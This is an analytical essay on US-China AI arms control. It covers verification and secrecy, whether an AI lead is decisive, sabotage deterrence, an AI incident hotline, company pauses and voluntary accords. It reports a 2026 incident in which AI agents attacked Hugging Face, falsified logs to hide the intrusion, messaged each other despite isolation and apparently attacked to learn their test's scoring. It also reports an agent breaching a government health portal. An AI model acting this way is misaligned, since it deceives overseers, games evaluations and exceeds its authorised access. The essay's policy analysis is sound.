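Laws in each country would require laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters to keep records that they could not alter without leaving traces. A technical office run by both governments would compare these records with lists of chips and with other monitoring. If the records did not match, the office could ask for limited access to a site. The governments would agree in advance what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. They would also need help from other countries with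 suitable chips, because a developer might train a model abroad or spread the work over several sites.

The records would also be useful to a spy. A rival who learned that 29,000 chips in a particular building had started a 100-day run in March would know roughly how large the new model was, when to expect it and which building to hack or bomb. The same conflict between inspection and secrecy led Saddam Hussein to obstruct inspectors after he had given up his weapons. Better technology does not necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that small satellites and AI can make it easier both to check an agreement and to gain a military advantage from the same information.

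Suppose each record that a government hands over adds d to the inspectors' chance of catching a violation and gives away r secrets. If they want a chance of D, the cost in secrets is

r × D / d

With D at 60 per cent, d at 5 percentage points and r at one, the government hands over 12 records and loses 12 secrets. If AI tools help the inspectors find twice as much evidence of cheating in each record but three times as many secrets, the government hands over only six records but loses 18 secrets. The agreement is then easier to check, but harder for the government to accept because it loses more secrets.

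The way out is to make violations easier to detect without revealing more secrets. Daley describes chips that could use cryptography to prove how much work they had done without revealing what they had calculated, which would do the same job as the missile sensor under the INF Treaty. But China and the United States would each have reason to distrust chips designed by the other's companies, and older and smuggled chips would lack this feature.

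Daley's main point is that these problems make each other worse. If governments protect their secrets, some uncertainty remains, and opponents at home can use it to demand more inspection, which would expose more secrets. One such opponent, the American defence research institute NIPP (2026), claims that China favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat, while the law would hold American companies to the agreement. Only wide access for inspectors in China could satisfy that objection, and Beijing would ask for the same access to American data centres.

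## Whether the conditions for the earlier agreements exist for AI

Some of the conditions that made earlier weapons limits possible are missing for AI, and the others hold only in part. One condition is that governments want a limit. A way to verify how much computation chips had done would be no use if neither government wanted one. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline and the test ban within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, and on limits to their missiles once each could destroy the other. Nixon gave up biological weapons that were of little use to him. In all these cases, governments owned the weapons and could make commitments about them.

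### Whether an AI lead can be decisive

Once nuclear arms had reached their strategic plateau, a government could sign a limit without much fear that its rival would win by cheating. Nobody knows whether AI has such a plateau. If the capability of the best systems, on some useful measure, doubles every year, a developer six months ahead has systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If AI speeds up AI research and the doubling time falls to four months, the same lead makes its systems about 2.8 times as capable. A leader might then break through its rival's defences before the rival could catch up. But the advantage could also level off, since a system that scores twice as well on a test may be little more useful to an army.

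President Trump, whose administration calls AI "super intelligence" or SI, told reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). A leader who believes this has no reason to accept parity, and Kluth points out that Beijing sees no way to slow down while it is slightly behind.

The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons limit what a lead in AI can achieve. His argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do important tasks of almost any kind at least as well as people. He thinks AGI would not give any country a reliable way to destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, or a perfect defence against any that survived, because both tasks are enormously complex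 and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. The rival could also add decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect their controls from outside networks and find other ways to deliver them.

If an attacker with AGI had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of China's 620 or so warheads, independently of the others, the chance of stopping them all would be 0.99^620, or about 0.2 per cent. At 99.9 per cent for each warhead, it would still be 54 per cent. A cyberattack on the Chinese command system might improve the odds by stopping many warheads at once, but the attacker would have to risk its own cities on a method it had never tried.

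If Fearon is right, the loser of the AI race might become much poorer and weaker, but the winner could not safely invade it. The stakes of the race would then be more like those of the later Cold War. This argument does not apply to a country without nuclear weapons, and it reduces the danger only if leaders believe it. Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that a government might attack because it feared its rival would soon be capable of a disarming strike, even if no such strike was possible.

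Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups who could use AGI to make biological or chemical weapons. Threats of nuclear retaliation would do little to deter them. The United States and China could share an interest in keeping such abilities from others, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

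In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, proposed a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried to build AI that could let it dominate the rest, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by tampering with training runs or hacking data centres and, as a last resort, by bombing them. Large data centres are hard to hide or protect, so each government would know that it could not win such a race without interference. The three recommended agreeing on which projects would provoke an attack and building data centres far from cities.

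Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas this threat has to be carried out before the rival succeeds. The closer precedent is therefore the plan by some of Kennedy's officials to destroy China's nuclear plants before it had a bomb.

Let p be a government's estimate of the chance that its rival's project will give the rival a decisive advantage, L the loss if it does, s the chance that sabotage prevents this, and r the expected cost of the rival's retaliation. Sabotage looks worthwhile when

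s × p × L > r

With L at 100, r at 10 and s at one half, the government will attack once p passes 20 per cent. The rival can avoid an attack by staying below that level, but only if both governments estimate p in roughly the same way. A decisive training run may look just like an ordinary one, whereas a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else at close range. If accounting for Fearon's argument reduced L to 40, the government would attack only once p passed 50 per cent, so a mistaken estimate of p would be less likely to start a fight.

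Mueller adds that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations may remain covert, and a government cannot credibly threaten to punish an attacker it cannot identify. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, fears that a state could feel forced to strike first if it thought its rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. Sarah Kreps thinks the uncertain years before AGI are the most dangerous, and that a faster, more open race might be safer because it would shorten them. But a government that expects sabotage has a strong reason to hide its progress, so threatening sabotage would probably prolong the uncertainty.

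### Whether the shock of July 2026 was enough

Fear has sometimes produced quick results. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, every American nuclear utility joined a new institute for operating safety, as Ferguson notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026). After Hiroshima, however, governments failed to agree on a remedy even though they agreed on the danger.

The most alarming AI incident so far was the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models and data. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide the intrusion by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged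 more than 70,000 messages and files, and that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how their test was scored. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

Before July, American policy was to leave AI companies alone. In March the White House told Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, and on 2 June Trump signed an order asking some companies to submit powerful models for a voluntary government review 30 days before release. After July, Washington proposed an alert system to China and signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies. The timing suggests that the Hugging Face attack helped bring about both, but the attack did not persuade Trump to regulate. At the November summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree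 on human control of military SI*.

In 1962 two leaders spent days fearing that their own countries would be destroyed, whereas no deaths were reported when one American company's AI agents attacked another American company in July 2026. Beijing could regard that attack as an American problem, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that AI-based attacks came from Chinese models. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council expects fatal military mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". That may be too pessimistic, because a fright can also lead to an agreement years later, as the test ban did nine years after Castle Bravo.

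### A hotline for AI incidents

Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and the discussion did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the channel in Washington that week, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced another round of talks for November.

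| | 1963 hotline | 2026 AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Eight months after the Cuban crisis | Two months after the Hugging Face attack |
| Purpose | Any emergency that could lead to war | Serious incidents involving either side's AI |
| Who uses it | The leaders in both capitals | Not public |
| Who first learns of an accident | Usually the government that owns the weapon | Usually a private company |
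| What followed within two months | A partial ban on nuclear tests | New American restrictions on chips |

The US and Chinese governments have not said publicly what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Specialists who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an alert might follow if an AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. If an attack like the one on Hugging Face crossed the border, it would clearly meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's.

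Even a low threshold would not guarantee a quick warning. The Hugging Face attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). During that week, OpenAI could not have told the White House whose agents were responsible. Triolo says both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents. They would also need to protect what they learned, because a warning about an escaped model would reveal something about its capabilities to a rival.

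The two governments set the next round of talks for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent had said the agenda would include ways of testing models before release. It is still unclear whether the meeting took place.

### What it would cost to stop

Nixon gave up a biological research programme that cost about $20 million a year. Far more money is at stake in AI. Ferguson lists the need to finance up to $9 trillion of investment over five years among the few limits on the AI race. Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue alone had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). Frudd quotes Trump telling Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". The armed forces also want AI, and in September Defense Secretary Pete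 Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare.

Governments can still give up uses of AI that they value little. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

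The promise is easy to make because few commanders would want a machine to start a war without them. It may also change little, because an officer who approved every AI recommendation within seconds would arguably still keep it. Liao says the Chinese army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies, and that officers under pressure may come to rely on AI recommendations.

Some companies have stopped work for a while. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused training of its latest models until it was confident of additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). It also shelved a model planned for October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after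 internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

A training pause costs a company little money at first, because customers keep paying for its existing models. The main harm is to its lead over rivals. A developer six months ahead loses about a twelfth of its lead if it stops for two weeks while its rivals continue, and all of it if it stops for six months. The August pause is therefore weak evidence that a company would accept a long halt. The September pause is better evidence, because OpenAI set no date for resuming and gave up a release.

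### Promises by companies

Private companies own the leading AI models, so the American government has to persuade or compel them to accept limits. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

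Ferguson cites Andy Hall's conditions for successful self-regulation in the United States: independent experts to assess the companies, a penalty for staying out, enough members to prevent free-riding, and regulators, insurers or courts to back it up. The accord's auditors might supply independent assessment if they are free to criticise. Six important companies are a fair start on membership, but none is a Chinese developer. A company that refuses to sign faces no obvious penalty, and no regulator enforces the promises.

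Companies can act faster than governments. OpenAI stopped training within days of an incident, while START I took nine years to negotiate. But one company cannot stop its competitors, which is why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the industry to slow down together. Gilad Abiri suggests in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that Washington and Beijing should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

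In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say they think ordinary arms control is a poor fit for AI because military and civilian systems are so alike. They instead propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for instance with watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to valuable markets. These incentives are stronger than those created by a signature at the White House, but the scheme would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a company's own test.

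### Détente, prohibition or a lead

Ferguson, a historian, wants the United States and China to move quickly to a new détente based on AI arms control. He compares the present with the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the superpowers came close to war over Cuba and then began to limit their weapons. He also argues that less competition between the two countries would relieve the pressure on American companies to behave ruthlessly. Public opinion may help, since 76 per cent of Americans in one poll he cites said AI needed regulation.

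Kluth suggests the stag hunt as a model of what the two countries could gain by cooperating. Two hunters who work together catch a stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the other catches nothing. If half a stag is worth 10 to each hunter and a rabbit is worth 2, a hunter does better to cooperate if he thinks his partner is more than 20 per cent likely to stay. Détente can work on those terms. But if winning the AI race alone were worth 15, each country would do better by racing even if it were certain that the other would stop, and trust would not help. Ferguson's proposal therefore depends heavily on whether an AI lead is decisive.

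An agreement between the United States and China on AI also depends on politics outside AI. The détente of the 1960s began with a settlement over Germany, while the United States was still far ahead in nuclear arms, so China does not have to catch up in AI before the two countries can reach an agreement. The nearest equivalent to Germany is Taiwan, which also makes most of the world's advanced chips. When Xi raised Taiwan in Shenzhen, Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026), which is well short of a settlement.

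Others want a ban. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Wang, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. The case for a ban is that an uncontrollable system is no use even to the country that builds it. Suppose success would bring a benefit of 10 and losing control a harm of 90. The expected harm of building the system then exceeds the expected benefit if the chance of losing control is above 10 per cent. Trump, who calls the technology "almost completely good", presumably thinks the chance is much lower. If only one country banned such systems, it would still be exposed to one built elsewhere.

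The American government argues for keeping its lead mainly on grounds of defence. "There's no turning back on this," Bessent said in an interview quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026), and he described American AI companies as the country's shield against foreign AI. Defenders with better models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers use them, which is a good reason not to stop alone but a poor reason to reject limits that bind both the United States and China. A lead also gives no protection against accidents at home, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American.

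The administration's position is less rigid than its slogans. Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, although his government had tightened chip restrictions three days before it. They are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).
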